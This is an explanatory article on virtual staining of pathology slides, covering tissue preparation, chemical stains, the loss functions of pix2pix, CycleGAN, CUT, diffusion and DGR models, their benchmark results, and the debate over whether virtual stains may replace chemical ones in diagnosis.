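# Virtual Staining of Pathology Slides: How Synthetic Tissue Images Are Made and Whether They Can Be Relied On

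## Stained slides, and what a virtual stain is

Virtual staining uses a neural network to turn a microscope image of tissue into a picture of how the same tissue would look with a chemical stain. Pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease by examining tissue, normally work from slides that a laboratory has dyed, and the network replaces some or all of that dyeing. Researchers have proposed using the pictures to train other software, to assist pathologists, and to replace dyed slides. How far a picture can be relied on depends on its use and on the image it was made from.

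### From biopsy to diagnosis

*The BRIDGE dataset* (Mielcarz, Durślewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory work behind 869 prostate biopsy slides from 169 patients of an oncology centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland. In a prostate biopsy, for example, a doctor who suspects cancer takes several thin cores of the gland with a hollow needle. The cores go into formalin, which preserves the tissue by chemically bonding its proteins together. Ethanol then draws out the water, and the solvent xylene removes the ethanol, according to the medical reference StatPearls. Paraffin wax fills the tissue and leaves a block firm enough to slice.

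A technician cuts the block into sections, mounts each one on a glass slide, and removes the wax so that the dyes can reach the tissue. The laboratory in Bydgoszcz cut sections 3.5 micrometres thick, which is thinner than a typical cell nucleus. It removed the wax by warming the slides at 60 °C for half an hour and passing them through two five-minute baths of xylene. A staining machine then applied the dyes, and a coverslip sealed the tissue.

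The pathologist can now look at the slide through a microscope or on a screen. To put it on a screen, a scanner photographs the slide at high magnification and joins the photographs into one file, the whole-slide image. Each pixel of the Bydgoszcz scans covers 0.25 micrometres, and such an image can exceed 100,000 pixels along one side, according to Levy and Vaickus's *Virtual staining* (2022), an entry in an online pathology reference. That is usually far too large for a neural network to process at once, so software cuts the image into small square tiles (many papers call them patches), which the network processes one at a time.

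In *Use of Deep Learning to Develop and Analyze Computational Hematoxylin and Eosin* (2020), Rana, Lowe and colleagues trained networks on prostate biopsies and used about 87,000 pairs of tiles, each 1,024 pixels wide. At the Bydgoszcz resolution, such a tile spans about a quarter of a millimetre of tissue, and a scan of 100,000 by 100,000 pixels would contain more than 9,000 of them. When a slide is virtually stained tile by tile, neighbouring tiles can come out in slightly different colours, or with a structure broken at the join. *Seamless Whole Slide Label-Free Virtual Staining* (2026) proposes a method for removing these seams, on the grounds that they disturb the continuity a pathologist relies on.

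In Bydgoszcz, a specialist in urological pathology read all 869 stained scans, found no cancer on 502 of them, and gave nearly all the rest a Gleason score. This score rates a prostate cancer by adding numbers for its two main growth patterns, and it strongly influences the choice of treatment. It depends on whether the glands are separate, fused or gone. A computed image of the same biopsy would have to show those features accurately.

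### What the stains show

An unstained section looks transparent under an ordinary microscope (*Optical digital twins for disease prevention, diagnosis, therapy, and intervention*), so there is little to grade. The routine stain is hematoxylin and eosin, or H&E. Hematoxylin binds to acidic material, above all the DNA in cell nuclei, and turns it blue-purple. Eosin binds to basic material, which includes much of the rest of the cell, and turns it pink. Together they give a general view of the tissue, showing how large and irregular the nuclei are, how the cells are arranged, and where one tissue ends and another begins. H&E accounts for about 80% of all staining of human tissue, according to an estimate cited in *Deep learning-based transformation of H&E stained tissues into special stains* (de Haan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021).

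Some questions need more contrast than H&E gives. Special stains pick out one component of the tissue, and immunohistochemistry (IHC) marks one particular protein.

| Stain | What it colours | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| H&E | Nuclei blue-purple, most other material pink | Nearly every case |
| Masson's trichrome | Collagen, the main protein of scar tissue, blue | Scarring of the heart, lungs or kidneys |
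| Periodic acid-Schiff (PAS) | Carbohydrate-rich material magenta | Kidney disease |
| Jones silver stain | Basement membranes, the thin sheets that underlie cells, black | Kidney disease |
| Congo red | Amyloid, an abnormal protein deposit, red to orange | Amyloidosis |
| Prussian blue | Iron bright blue | Iron overload |
| IHC for HER2 | The HER2 protein on tumour cells | Choice of breast cancer drugs |

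Unlike the dyes, IHC uses an antibody that binds to a specific protein, and a coloured label makes the antibody visible. Formalin can hide the binding site, so the laboratory often has to uncover it first with heat or enzymes, a step called antigen retrieval. IHC can reveal molecular differences that are hard to see in H&E. For example, two breast cancers can look much alike in H&E but carry different amounts of HER2, and a patient's eligibility for drugs that target HER2 depends on that amount.

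According to StatPearls, a special stain highlights one component so selectively that other structures drop from view, so laboratories often make several slides from one specimen. Staining can permanently alter the chemistry and structure of the tissue, as Tweel (2023) notes in *Virtual Histology with Photon Absorption Remote Sensing*, so each further stain normally needs a fresh section from the block. A technician can instead wash out one stain and apply another, though Levy and Vaickus warn that this can distort the tissue considerably. Fluorescent labels in several colours can also mark several proteins together.

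The usual arrangement makes pathologists wait. De Haan and colleagues report that in many hospitals the H&E slide of a kidney biopsy is ready well before the special stains, which often follow on the next working day. The slides also never show quite the same thing. The sections are so thin that a nucleus in one may be missing from the next, and a small gland may have changed shape. These differences are a nuisance for a pathologist comparing two slides by eye, and a much bigger problem for a programmer teaching a network which H&E pixel corresponds to which HER2 pixel.

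### What counts as a virtual stain

A virtual stain is a computed image that shows tissue as if a given chemical stain had been applied. In chemical IHC, brown on a cell membrane marks a reaction that took place there. In a virtual version, brown means the network predicted, from the input image and its training, that the reaction would have taken place. The prediction can be wrong even when the image looks entirely normal.

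In label-free virtual staining, the input is an image of unstained tissue. Such tissue shows little contrast under ordinary light, so most groups have used other signals. In *Deep learning-based virtual histology staining using auto-fluorescence of label-free tissue*, Rivenson, Wang and colleagues (2018) lit unstained sections with near-ultraviolet light and photographed the faint glow that collagen, vitamins and other natural substances give off. Other groups measure how the tissue bends light or responds to laser pulses. Mielcarz and colleagues say that few pathology laboratories own the equipment these methods need, and they used an ordinary slide scanner instead. They scanned each slide with the wax still in, after its removal and again after H&E staining, which gave 2,607 images of 869 sections. Label-free methods leave the section untouched, so the laboratory can still stain it afterwards.

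Stain-to-stain translation starts with tissue that a laboratory has already stained, usually with H&E, and computes how it would look with another stain. De Haan and colleagues turned scans of H&E-stained kidney biopsies into virtual trichrome, PAS and Jones silver slides. The laboratory's work does not change, and the pathologist keeps the real H&E slide while gaining extra views of the same section, which chemically staining neighbouring sections cannot provide. But the network has only the H&E image to work from, and Levy and Vaickus note in their definition that the prediction relies on visible features of the tissue, "if they exist".

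Unlike a virtual stain, which always represents a real specimen, a wholly generated tissue image depicts no patient. The two can look the same on a screen and often come from related networks. A generator can start from random numbers (noise), a written description such as "moderately differentiated colon cancer", or a mask, which is a drawn map of where nuclei or glands should go. Because the resulting image has no specimen behind it, no real stain can prove it right or wrong, and it can be judged only on whether it is plausible and useful. *GAN-based Virtual Re-Staining (2019)*, an early attempt to compute IHC images from H&E, describes both virtual staining and generating additional tissue regions to enlarge training collections.

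Researchers use the term "virtual staining" inconsistently. *Deep learning-enabled virtual histological staining of biological samples* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies it to both label-free methods and stain-to-stain translation, while Levy and Vaickus define it as converting an already stained slide only. A success rate for "virtual staining" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the network started from an image of unstained or stained tissue.

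### From 2018 to 2026

Attempts to colour tissue by computation are older than the networks now in use. Sebastian, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Applications and challenges of utilizing digital pathology and AI-enabled workflows*, recount that early systems imaged tissue with special optics and used formulas to approximate the colours of H&E, but the results lacked cellular detail and looked unfamiliar to pathologists. Deep networks changed this from 2018, when Rivenson and colleagues produced virtual H&E, Jones and trichrome stains of five human tissues from autofluorescence, with a separate network for each combination of tissue and stain. In the same year another group translated PAS-stained kidney sections into other stains. H&E-to-IHC translation followed by early 2019. In December 2021, *Label-Free Virtual HER2 Immunohistochemical Staining of Breast Tissue using Deep Learning* (2021)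 presented what its authors believed was the first virtual IHC from unstained tissue. By early 2023 Bai and colleagues had tabulated 18 label-free studies, 15 of which produced H&E, and 16 studies of stain-to-stain translation, 12 of which started from H&E. Later work has increasingly addressed practical obstacles. In June 2026 the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2026) announced a method that tolerates training images that do not line up exactly, and in November the Bydgoszcz slides addressed the shortage of public data. Mielcarz and colleagues knew of only one other open human collection of the kind, with 87 pairs of skin slides from 22 patients. Clinical use has lagged behind. Crouch (2026), in *Virtual Staining of Nonclinical Study Slides*, still counts image quality, formal qualification and the supply of training material among the barriers in drug-safety studies.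 Sebastian and colleagues, one of whom works for the virtual-staining company Pictor Labs, find the technique most effective in research and call its clinical potential "untapped".

### What the pictures are for

Software that outlines nuclei or grades tumours needs many example images to learn from, and suitable ones are scarce. Virtual stains and wholly generated images can both add to the supply as synthetic training images. Nobody diagnoses a patient from them, and the developer can test the finished tool on real slides, so flaws in the images may show up as poor performance before anyone is harmed.

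Software can also read virtual stains directly, and the distinction is less clear in that case. Fischer (2025), in *Contrastive virtual staining enhances deep learning-based PDAC subtyping*, translated H&E images of pancreatic cancer into virtual IHC and used a classifier to sort the tumours from the virtual images. For the marker protein KRT81, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 0.66 on H&E alone to 0.77. The images came from real patients' tumours, so a hospital that acted on the classifier's answer would be relying on a virtual stain for diagnosis, even if no human looked at it.

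De Haan and colleagues intended virtual stains to assist pathologists with kidney biopsies. The pathologist reads the real H&E slide together with the virtual special stains, gives a preliminary diagnosis, and revises it if necessary when the chemical stains arrive. When a transplanted kidney is being rejected or inflammation is advancing quickly, a diagnosis one day earlier may matter to the patient. The final diagnosis still depends on the chemical stains, so a mistake in a virtual stain can be corrected when they arrive, although a doctor may already have begun treatment by then.

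Replacement removes that check, because the laboratory never makes the chemical stain and the pathologist or a program reads the virtual one instead. Mielcarz and colleagues call label-free staining a "replacement-level system" and say it needs stricter validation, across hospitals, scanners and methods of tissue preparation, because a hallucination (an invented or missing feature) can go unnoticed and affect every later step. They report that most studies have tested their networks on data from a single institution.

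A virtual stain can aid or replace chemical staining, whichever kind of input it is computed from. A laboratory could use a label-free virtual H&E as an aid, computing it for a quick preview and then staining the same section chemically. A hospital that chose a breast cancer drug based on a virtual HER2 image, without running the antibody test, would be replacing a chemical stain, even if the pathologist also had a real H&E slide.

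## How the models turn one image into another

All of these uses depend on a network that has learned from example images. The network's settings start out random, so its output is meaningless at first. Training runs thousands of tiles through the network, computes a number called the loss that measures how far each output falls short, and adjusts the settings to reduce it. Training uses no other definition of a good virtual stain, so the loss determines which features of the output have to match the real tissue and which the network can fill in freely.

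### From tissue to virtual slide

Developers first image the tissue that will serve as input. Brightness can vary for reasons unrelated to the tissue, such as autofluorescence fading under the microscope's light. Bai and colleagues describe how Rivenson's group corrected for this by subtracting each slide's mean brightness and dividing by the standard deviation.

Developers also need real examples of the target stain. In label-free work they can stain the section they have just photographed, while stain-to-stain work needs a restained section or a neighbouring one. De Haan's group avoided both by using networks to compute the H&E and special-stain images from one unstained section. These pairs match exactly, but Bai and colleagues warn that computed images may differ systematically from chemically stained ones.

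Registration then lines up the two images. In the procedure that Bai and colleagues describe, software finds the region of the stained slide that best correlates with the unstained image and corrects its rotation and scale. Matching individual cells in the last stage is difficult because a dark fluorescence image and a pink and purple one have little in common pixel by pixel. The developers therefore briefly train a rough staining network on the loosely matched images, recolour the fluorescence image with it, and compare the result with the real stain. Elastic registration, which stretches each small area separately, then makes the final match. *Deep Learning-Enabled Virtual Multiplexed Immunostaining of Label-Free Tissue for Vascular Invasion Assessment* follows this sequence and cuts the images into tiles 2,000 pixels wide just before the elastic stage. Developers also throw out tiles that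 contain deformed tissue, dust or air bubbles.

Training comes next, and it can take a long time, but developers do it only once. Afterwards the network translates tiles it has never seen, and a standard computer can finish a whole slide in a few minutes.

Finally, software reassembles the tiles, and seams appear between them. Lahiani, Gildenblat and colleagues (2018), in *Virtualization of tissue staining in digital pathology*, traced these seams to normalisation layers, the parts of a network that rescale its internal values, often using the average and spread of the tile being processed. A tile that is half empty glass has a different average from a neighbour full of tissue, so the same pink tissue can come out in two shades.

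### Paired training

If registration has worked, each input tile x comes with a tile y that shows the same spot in the target stain. The network that makes the picture is the generator, G, and its output is G(x). The simplest loss compares this output with y pixel by pixel:

L1 = E[ ‖y − G(x)‖₁ ]

The bars with the small 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences over all pixels, and E means the average over all training pairs. L1 is zero only if every pixel of every virtual tile matches the real tile.

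Used alone, a pixel loss produces blur. Often the input is compatible with several outputs, for example a slightly darker or slightly paler membrane, and the output with the lowest expected error is a compromise between them. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, chose absolute differences because they blur less than squared ones, and added an adversarial loss to sharpen the result. Their method, pix2pix, became the standard form of paired training. The adversarial loss is:

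A = E[ log D(x, y) ] + E[ log(1 − D(x, G(x))) ]

D is a second network, the discriminator. It receives the input tile together with a stained tile and estimates the probability that the stained tile is real. A is high when D's estimates are near 1 for real stains and near 0 for virtual ones. Training adjusts D to raise A and G to lower it, so each network improves in response to the other. The generator's full objective is A + λ·L1, where λ is the weight on the pixel error. Isola and colleagues set λ to 100.

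They also measured what each part contributes, using street scenes instead of tissue. The generator produced photographs from maps marking which pixels were road, car or building. A program trained on real photographs then labelled the generated ones, and the score was the share of pixels whose label matched the map.

| Loss | Pixels labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| L1 alone | 42% |
| Adversarial, D sees only the output | 22% |
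| Adversarial, D sees input and output | 57% |
| L1 plus adversarial, D sees input and output | 66% |
| Real photographs | 80% |

The 22% came from a generator that had collapsed into producing almost the same picture whatever the input. A discriminator that never receives the input can only reward realism, so a generator can earn that reward by repeating one realistic picture. Bai and colleagues describe an equivalent failure in tissue images, where a generator trained on this kind of loss alone copies the colours and patterns of the target stain without learning which structure they belong to.

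Even the combined loss doesn't fully constrain the output. Isola's discriminator scores patches of 70 by 70 pixels and averages the scores. On the Bydgoszcz scans, 70 pixels cover 17.5 micrometres, the width of a cell or two, so the adversarial loss does little to check whether a whole gland looks plausible. When the input doesn't determine the stain, the pixel error pushes the output towards a compromise between the possible stains, while the adversarial loss pushes it towards a sharp, definite image that may be wrong.

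### Why the images rarely line up

Paired training treats the target image as the correct answer for the input image at every pixel. When the two images come from neighbouring sections, this is partly false, because some nuclei appear in only one section and shifting or stretching the images cannot match them.

Staining the same section avoids that problem, but heat, solvents and washing still stretch and shrink the tissue. *Virtual birefringence imaging and histological staining of amyloid deposits in label-free tissue* reports that the distortion can differ from one field of view to the next, so no single correction fits a whole slide. The two images may also come from different microscopes, each with its own optical flaws. On the Bydgoszcz scans, a misalignment of only ten pixels, or 2.5 micrometres, could put the brown line of a HER2-positive membrane inside the cell.

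Misaligned pairs make the blur worse. If the real nucleus lies a little to the left of the input nucleus in some pairs and a little to the right in others, the model minimises pixel error by smearing the nucleus across both positions. *UNIStainNet* (2026) describes this as a bias of paired methods trained on neighbouring sections.

Better alignment takes labour and computing. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Virtual Staining via Morphology Preservation and Histopathological Realism Constraints*, say that building a good paired collection requires inspecting images manually and excluding badly aligned samples, which leaves only a limited share of the images. The computing required can also be prohibitive. For a very large set of autopsy images, *Virtual histological staining of unlabeled autopsy tissue* (2023) estimated that conventional elastic registration would take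 months and more than a terabyte of storage. The researchers instead trained the generator alongside a registration network, which compares the virtual stain with the roughly aligned real one and quickly outputs a map of how far each pixel has moved.

### Unpaired training

Another way out is to do without pairs. The developer collects one set of tiles in the input form and another in the target stain, from different patients if necessary. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, introduced the usual method, CycleGAN. Its discriminator sees the stained tile without the input:

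A = E[ log D(y) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(x))) ]

This loss forces the virtual tiles, as a collection, to look like the real ones, but it doesn't determine which output belongs to which input. A network could turn every tumour tile into a flawless picture of healthy tissue and every healthy tile into a flawless picture of a tumour, and if the two were equally common, the loss would be as low as for a correct translation. Zhu and colleagues point out that infinitely many mappings satisfy this loss.

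To narrow the choice, CycleGAN trains a second generator, F, that translates the target stain back into the input form and has a discriminator of its own. The cycle-consistency loss penalises any difference after a round trip:

C = E[ ‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ ] + E[ ‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁ ]

The cycle-consistency loss, C, has two terms. The first measures how much an input tile changes when it is translated into the target stain and back. The second measures the same for a real tile in the target stain, translated to the input type and back. The full objective adds both adversarial losses to λ·C, with λ set to 10.

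The round trip forces G to keep enough information about the tissue for F to rebuild the input, but G can still get the colours wrong. If G painted HER2-positive membranes pale and negative ones brown, and F applied the opposite rule, F would still rebuild every tile correctly. The adversarial loss would not penalise the error either, as long as the collection contained about the right amount of brown. Wang and colleagues make the general point that matching whole collections cannot determine the correct local relationship between tissue and stain.

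Cycle consistency is also too strict because it assumes that each image of one type corresponds to exactly one image of the other. But an H&E tile contains pink detail that a HER2 tile mostly lacks, and F can restore that detail only if G has left some trace of it in the virtual stain.

Bai and colleagues conclude that unpaired training generally performs worse than paired training but is valuable where pairs are unavailable. They also note that label-free fluorescence images have dark backgrounds, while stained slides have white ones. Without pixel-level guidance, this difference can disrupt the translation, so some developers invert the brightness first.

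### Contrastive methods

Park, Efros and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation*, dropped the return trip. Their method, CUT, keeps the adversarial loss and requires that each small patch of the output be traceable to the input patch at the same position. The first half of the generator, plus a small extra network, converts every patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes its content. For one output patch the loss is:

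ℓ = −log [ exp(v·p/τ) / ( exp(v·p/τ) + Σ exp(v·nᵢ/τ) ) ]

Here v is the vector of the output patch, p is the vector of the input patch in the same place, and the sum runs over the vectors nᵢ of other patches from the same input tile. The product v·p is large when the two vectors are similar. The constant τ, set to 0.07, controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is close to zero when v is much more similar to p than to any nᵢ, and CUT adds it up over many positions and several patch sizes.

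On the standard test of turning horses into zebras, CUT scored 45.5 and CycleGAN scored 77.2 on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. Lower scores are better. CUT's training steps were also faster, at 0.24 seconds each compared with 0.40 for CycleGAN. But in one failure case, CUT was given a horse in an unfamiliar pose and painted the zebra texture on the background.

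In tissue, this loss pushes the model to keep glands as glands, in the same place. It does not determine the colour, because a brown membrane and a pale one can match the same input equally well. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-aware Pathological Consistency Matching for Weakly-Paired IHC Virtual Staining*, report that glands with the same structure can also end up stained differently, because the method matches patches one by one. They add a network that links similar patches across the tile.

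Other variants restore some information about the real stain. ASP, reviewed in *UNIStainNet*, compares the output with the neighbouring section and gives less weight to regions where the two disagree. Wang and colleagues combine a small set of registered pairs with many unpaired H&E tiles. For the unpaired tiles, one loss compares edges in the output and input, and another uses a network trained on pathology images and text to check that the output fits a written description of the target stain. The description is the same for every tile, so it can push the output towards plausible HER2 staining but provides no information about how much HER2 a particular tumour has.

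### Diffusion models

The methods so far produce the virtual stain in a single pass. A diffusion model builds it in many small steps, starting from random noise. During training, software takes a real stained tile x₀ and mixes noise into it:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The step number t says how far the mixing has gone, ε is the random noise, and aₜ is the share of the signal that remains, which falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. The network N receives the noisy tile, the step number and a condition c, which in virtual staining is the input image or something computed from it. It has to predict the noise:

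L = E[ ‖ε − N(xₜ, t, c)‖² ]

To stain a new tile, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise that N predicts. There is no discriminator, which avoids the instability of training two competing networks. The loss forces the output to resemble real stains that occur with inputs like c. When several stains fit the same tissue, the model picks one at random, so a second run can give a different result. Labmedica's *AI Performs Virtual Tissue Staining at Super-Resolution* describes how one research team reduced this variation by changing how the model samples and by averaging. Averaging makes the output more repeatable, but it doesn't add information about which stain is correct.

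*Unifying Diffusion Models' Latent Space, with Applications to CycleDiffusion and Guidance* (2022) extends the approach to unpaired images. Its method, CycleDiffusion, recovers the sequence of noise values from which a diffusion model for the input form would have produced a given image. A diffusion model for the target form then starts from the same noise. No loss compares the two images, so their match depends on both models producing the same layout from the same noise. That may be good enough for turning a horse into a zebra, but a pathologist needs every nucleus to stay in the same position. A later method, *CycleDiff* (2025), trains a translation network with a cycle-consistency loss at every denoising step. Its experiments translate photographs, such as cats into dogs.

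Diffusion models also need a lot of data. In *StainDiffuser*, Kataria, Knudsen and Elhabian (2024) put the requirement at millions of samples, far more than most staining projects have. They trained their model on two related tasks at once so that it would need less data.

HistDiT (Saleem, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a recent model designed to turn H&E images of breast cancer into HER2 images, deals with both problems. It first compresses each 512-pixel tile into a grid 64 cells wide and runs the diffusion on that grid, which saves computation. Two inputs guide the denoising. One is the compressed H&E tile, which gives the location of the tissue structures. The other is a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises what kind of tissue the tile contains, produced by UNI, a network pretrained on a very large collection of pathology slides. Both inputs come from the H&E image, so neither contains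 any measurement of HER2.

Saleem and colleagues trained the model on two public collections, using about 4,000 tile pairs from each and keeping about 1,000 for testing. The pairs come from neighbouring sections, and misalignment affects the diffusion loss much as it affects the pixel error, because x₀ is the misaligned real stain. To reduce the blur, they gave the squared error a weight of 0.7 and added the absolute error with a weight of 0.3. This gives less weight to the occasional large errors that misalignment is assumed to cause, but it doesn't locate or correct the misalignment.

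### DGR: training on pairs that do not line up

The method that HKUST announced in 2026 tries to correct the misalignment during training. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Misalignment-Resistant Virtual Staining to Accelerate Histopathology Workflows*, call it DGR, for decoupled generation and registration, and *Nature Communications* published the work in 2026. It builds on RegGAN, an earlier method for magnetic resonance images. RegGAN trains a registration network R together with the generator and uses this pixel error:

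E[ ‖R(G(x), y) ∘ G(x) − y‖₁ ]

R compares the virtual stain with the misaligned real one and outputs a map of shifts. The symbol ∘ means that software moves the pixels of G(x) according to that map before comparing them with y, so the loss no longer penalizes the generator for misalignment in y. RegGAN has become a common compromise, and *Label-Free Whole Slide Virtual Multi-Staining Using Dual-Excitation Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Microscopy* (2025) uses it because small misalignments remain even after careful registration.

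Ma and colleagues point out that RegGAN's loss ensures that the output matches y after R shifts it, but not that the output itself lines up with x. If the generator draws every nucleus five pixels too far to the left, R can move the nuclei back before the comparison. The loss then stays low, even though the nuclei are in the wrong place on the finished virtual slide.

DGR keeps the first registration network, now R₁, and adds a second, R₂, which checks the virtual stain against the input:

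T₁ = E[ ‖R₂(x, G(x)) ∘ G(x) − G(x)‖₁ ]

If G(x) lies exactly on top of x, there is nothing to shift and T₁ is zero. But R₂ could also reach zero by reporting "no shift" for every pair it receives, so a further loss makes it do real work:

T₂ = E[ ‖R₂(x, y) ∘ G(x) − R₁(G(x), y) ∘ G(x)‖₁ ]

If the virtual stain G(x) is aligned with the input x, the shift between x and y must equal the shift between G(x) and y. T₂ requires R₂ to find the same shift from x and y that R₁ finds from G(x) and y. Because x and y are misaligned, a result of "no shift" now gives a large error.

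Training alternates between updating G and R₁ together, updating R₂, and updating the discriminator. The generator's loss combines the pixel error (weight 10), a measure of structural similarity (0.5), a penalty on jagged shift maps (10), the adversarial loss (0.1) and T₁ (5). Each training step takes about 70 milliseconds because of the extra networks, compared with 29 for RegGAN. Only the generator is needed after training.

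Ma and colleagues tested DGR on five datasets. The first has 15 slides of breast and lung cancer, photographed unstained under ultraviolet light and then stained with H&E. The second comes from the Prince of Wales Hospital in Hong Kong, where the laboratory stained sections with H&E, washed them with acid alcohol, and restained them with PAS-AB, a combination of PAS and the dye Alcian blue. The third, which Ma and colleagues call external, has the same two stains on sections from other patients at that hospital. The fourth is a public collection of H&E images matched with fluorescent multiplex IHC (mIHC), which shows nuclei, tumour cells and T cells in three colours. The fifth, also public, has images of the same H&E slides from two scanners, and the task is to convert one scanner's colours into the other's.

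The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a score in decibels that rises as the average squared difference from the real stain falls.

| Task | Test tiles | pix2pix | CycleGAN | RegGAN | DGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstained to H&E | 4,422 | 23.0 | 18.5 | 26.4 | 27.8 |
| H&E to PAS-AB | 1,191 | 17.5 | 13.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| H&E to PAS-AB, other patients | 2,841 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 15.4 | 17.0 |
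| H&E to mIHC | 945 | 25.0 | 21.7 | 26.0 | 27.3 |
| Scanner to scanner | over 7,300 | 17.0 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 23.8 |

DGR has the best score in every row, although its confidence interval overlaps RegGAN's on the second dataset. Pix2pix scores higher than CycleGAN on every task that produces a stain, but much worse on the scanner task. Misaligned pairs would explain that reversal, since paired training scores best again once registration is added.

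DGR did less well on FID. On the mIHC task it scored 56.1, against 33.2 for pix2pix and 36.2 for RegGAN, and CycleGAN had the best FID on the other patients' PAS-AB slides. DGR's tiles were closer to the correct answer pixel by pixel but, as a collection, looked less like real stains. HKUST's *Generative AI for misalignment-resistant virtual staining to accelerate histopathology workflows* (2026), a summary of the published version, reports that DGR had the highest score for outlining nuclei on the mIHC task. Its Dice score was 0.422, where 1 is a perfect overlap, so even the best method was far from reproducing the nuclei reliably.

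To test the effect of misalignment directly, Ma and colleagues took 11,918 well-aligned pairs of H&E and PAS-AB tiles and disturbed them at five levels of severity. At the worst level, they rotated the tiles by up to 5 degrees and shifted and rescaled them by up to 10%. A network without registration got steadily worse as the disturbance grew, registration alone slowed the decline, and the full DGR method held up best. At the worst level, DGR scored 3.4 decibels higher than the network without registration, so its average squared error was roughly half as large.

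The test moved whole tiles rigidly, whereas real tissue stretches unevenly. More importantly, all three staining tasks use two images of the same section, and DGR's reasoning depends on this. Much of the H&E-to-IHC data comes from neighbouring sections, where a registration network can shift a nucleus but cannot add one that is missing from the other section. DGR's results are therefore little evidence of how well it would work on the most common kind of HER2 training data.

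Ma and colleagues also tested whether a pathologist could tell the virtual images from real ones. One experienced pathologist sorted a mix of 250 virtual and 250 chemically stained H&E images, then did the same for PAS-AB. The pathologist was right about 52% of the time on H&E, and HKUST reports 52.4% for both stains. That is 262 correct answers out of 500, compared with about 250 expected from guessing.

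The result is good evidence that DGR's images look real as small tiles. Both datasets consist of tiles 128 pixels wide, so the pathologist presumably judged small groups of cells without the surrounding glands. HKUST says the result shows no significant "diagnostic difference", but the pathologist made no diagnoses, and a virtual tile that made a cancerous gland look convincingly benign would have counted as a success.

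## Four views on what virtual stains may be used for

A virtual tile that a pathologist can't tell from a real one may be good enough for training software but not for choosing a cancer drug. People who work on virtual staining disagree about which uses are acceptable. Some want virtual stains to replace chemical ones, while others would only add them to a real H&E slide. A third, more cautious group would use them in software and research but not in diagnosis. A fourth group thinks no doctor should read a virtual stain until someone can check the image translation that produced it.

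### Replacement

The best-known advocates of replacement are Aydogan Ozcan's group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), whose members founded Pictor Labs to develop the method commercially. The company's chief executive, Yair Rivenson, is quoted by Klein, in *AI Drives Sustainable Histology at Charles River Laboratories*, as saying that its long-term outlook is "to replace the staining workflow in histology". The scientific case appears most fully in Rivenson, de Haan and colleagues (2020), in *Emerging Advances to Transform Histopathology Using Virtual Staining*, and in the kidney study by de Haan and colleagues. Put together, it runs like this:

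1. What matters about a slide is whether a pathologist reaches the right diagnosis from it.
2. Unstained tissue produces optical signals from which a network can compute an image that leads to the same diagnosis.
3. Chemical staining has faults of its own, so a virtual stain has to be no worse than a chemical one, not perfect.
4. Chemical staining uses tissue, time, money and reagents that computation would save.

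Even the strongest advocates of virtual staining would let a laboratory skip the chemical stain only once the virtual one has proved no worse. Rivenson and colleagues want this shown in a clinical trial with many samples at several independent medical centres.

The most contested part of this argument is whether the diagnoses match. Megan Rothney, a vice president at Pictor Labs, told Allerton (2026) in *Doing More With Every Biopsy* that pathologists in the company's work had consistently reached the same interpretation from virtual and chemical stains. *Label-Free Evaluation of Lung and Heart Transplant Biopsies* describes agreement of about 80% to 95% as a robust demonstration of equivalence, because pathologists also disagree about chemically stained transplant biopsies. That defence depends on how often they disagree. De Haan and colleagues cite research in which pathologists contradicted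 their own earlier reading in only about 4% of cases. If that rate held for transplant biopsies, a 20% disagreement would be hard to explain as ordinary inconsistency.

### What replacement would save

Rothney's main argument is that virtual staining can save tissue. Biopsies are no larger than before, but antibody tests, DNA sequencing and newer methods that map molecules across a section now all need tissue from the same needle core. When too little is left for sequencing, a doctor may have to choose a treatment without the result, or the patient may need another biopsy. Label-free staining can produce several stains from one section and leave that section available for molecular tests. In a kidney biopsy example from Rivenson and colleagues, the virtual H&E shows inflammation, the virtual trichrome shows scarring, and the virtual Jones stain shows how far the tubules have wasted away,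 all in the same spot. Rothney gives no figure for how often biopsies run out, and a laboratory saves tissue only if virtual stains replace the extra sections it would otherwise cut and stain.

For time and money, the UCLA group collected typical figures in *Virtual histological staining of unlabeled autopsy tissue*.

| Chemical stain | Typical price per slide | Typical staining time |
|---|---|---|
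| H&E | $10–12 | At least 1 hour |
| Masson's trichrome | About $35 | 2–3 hours |
| IHC | $35–100 | 1–2 days |

At these prices, a panel of four antibody stains would cost $140 to $400. The group's network took less than two seconds per square millimetre on a computer with one graphics processor. A large scan, 25 millimetres on each side, could take up to about 20 minutes, and the group expects parallel processing to cut the time for a whole slide to one or two minutes. This is still a large saving over IHC, but only on staining, because the laboratory still has to fix the tissue, embed it in wax and cut it.

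The price of a slide also overstates what a hospital would save. The UCLA group did not calculate the savings, saying they depend on how each laboratory works. *Effects of Automation on Sustainability of Immunohistochemistry Laboratory*, which uses Serbian wages, puts the reagents for one IHC slide at €7.09 with a staining machine and €11.63 by hand. A hospital that kept its technicians and machines for other tests would save closer to those amounts than to $100. Reagents and other consumables make up 14% to 30% of a pathology laboratory's spending, according to figures the UCLA group cites, and stains are only part of that.

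Virtual staining has costs too. In 2020, when most pathologists still worked with glass slides and microscopes, Rivenson and colleagues estimated that moving every practice to digital slides would cost many millions of dollars, but argued that savings on staining would help pay for the change. According to the autopsy study, laboratories that have already gone digital would need no new microscopes, since clinical scanners already include fluorescence imaging. Mielcarz and colleagues, however, consider such equipment rare. Nobody has published a full account of costs and savings for a working hospital, so the financial case remains plausible but unproven.

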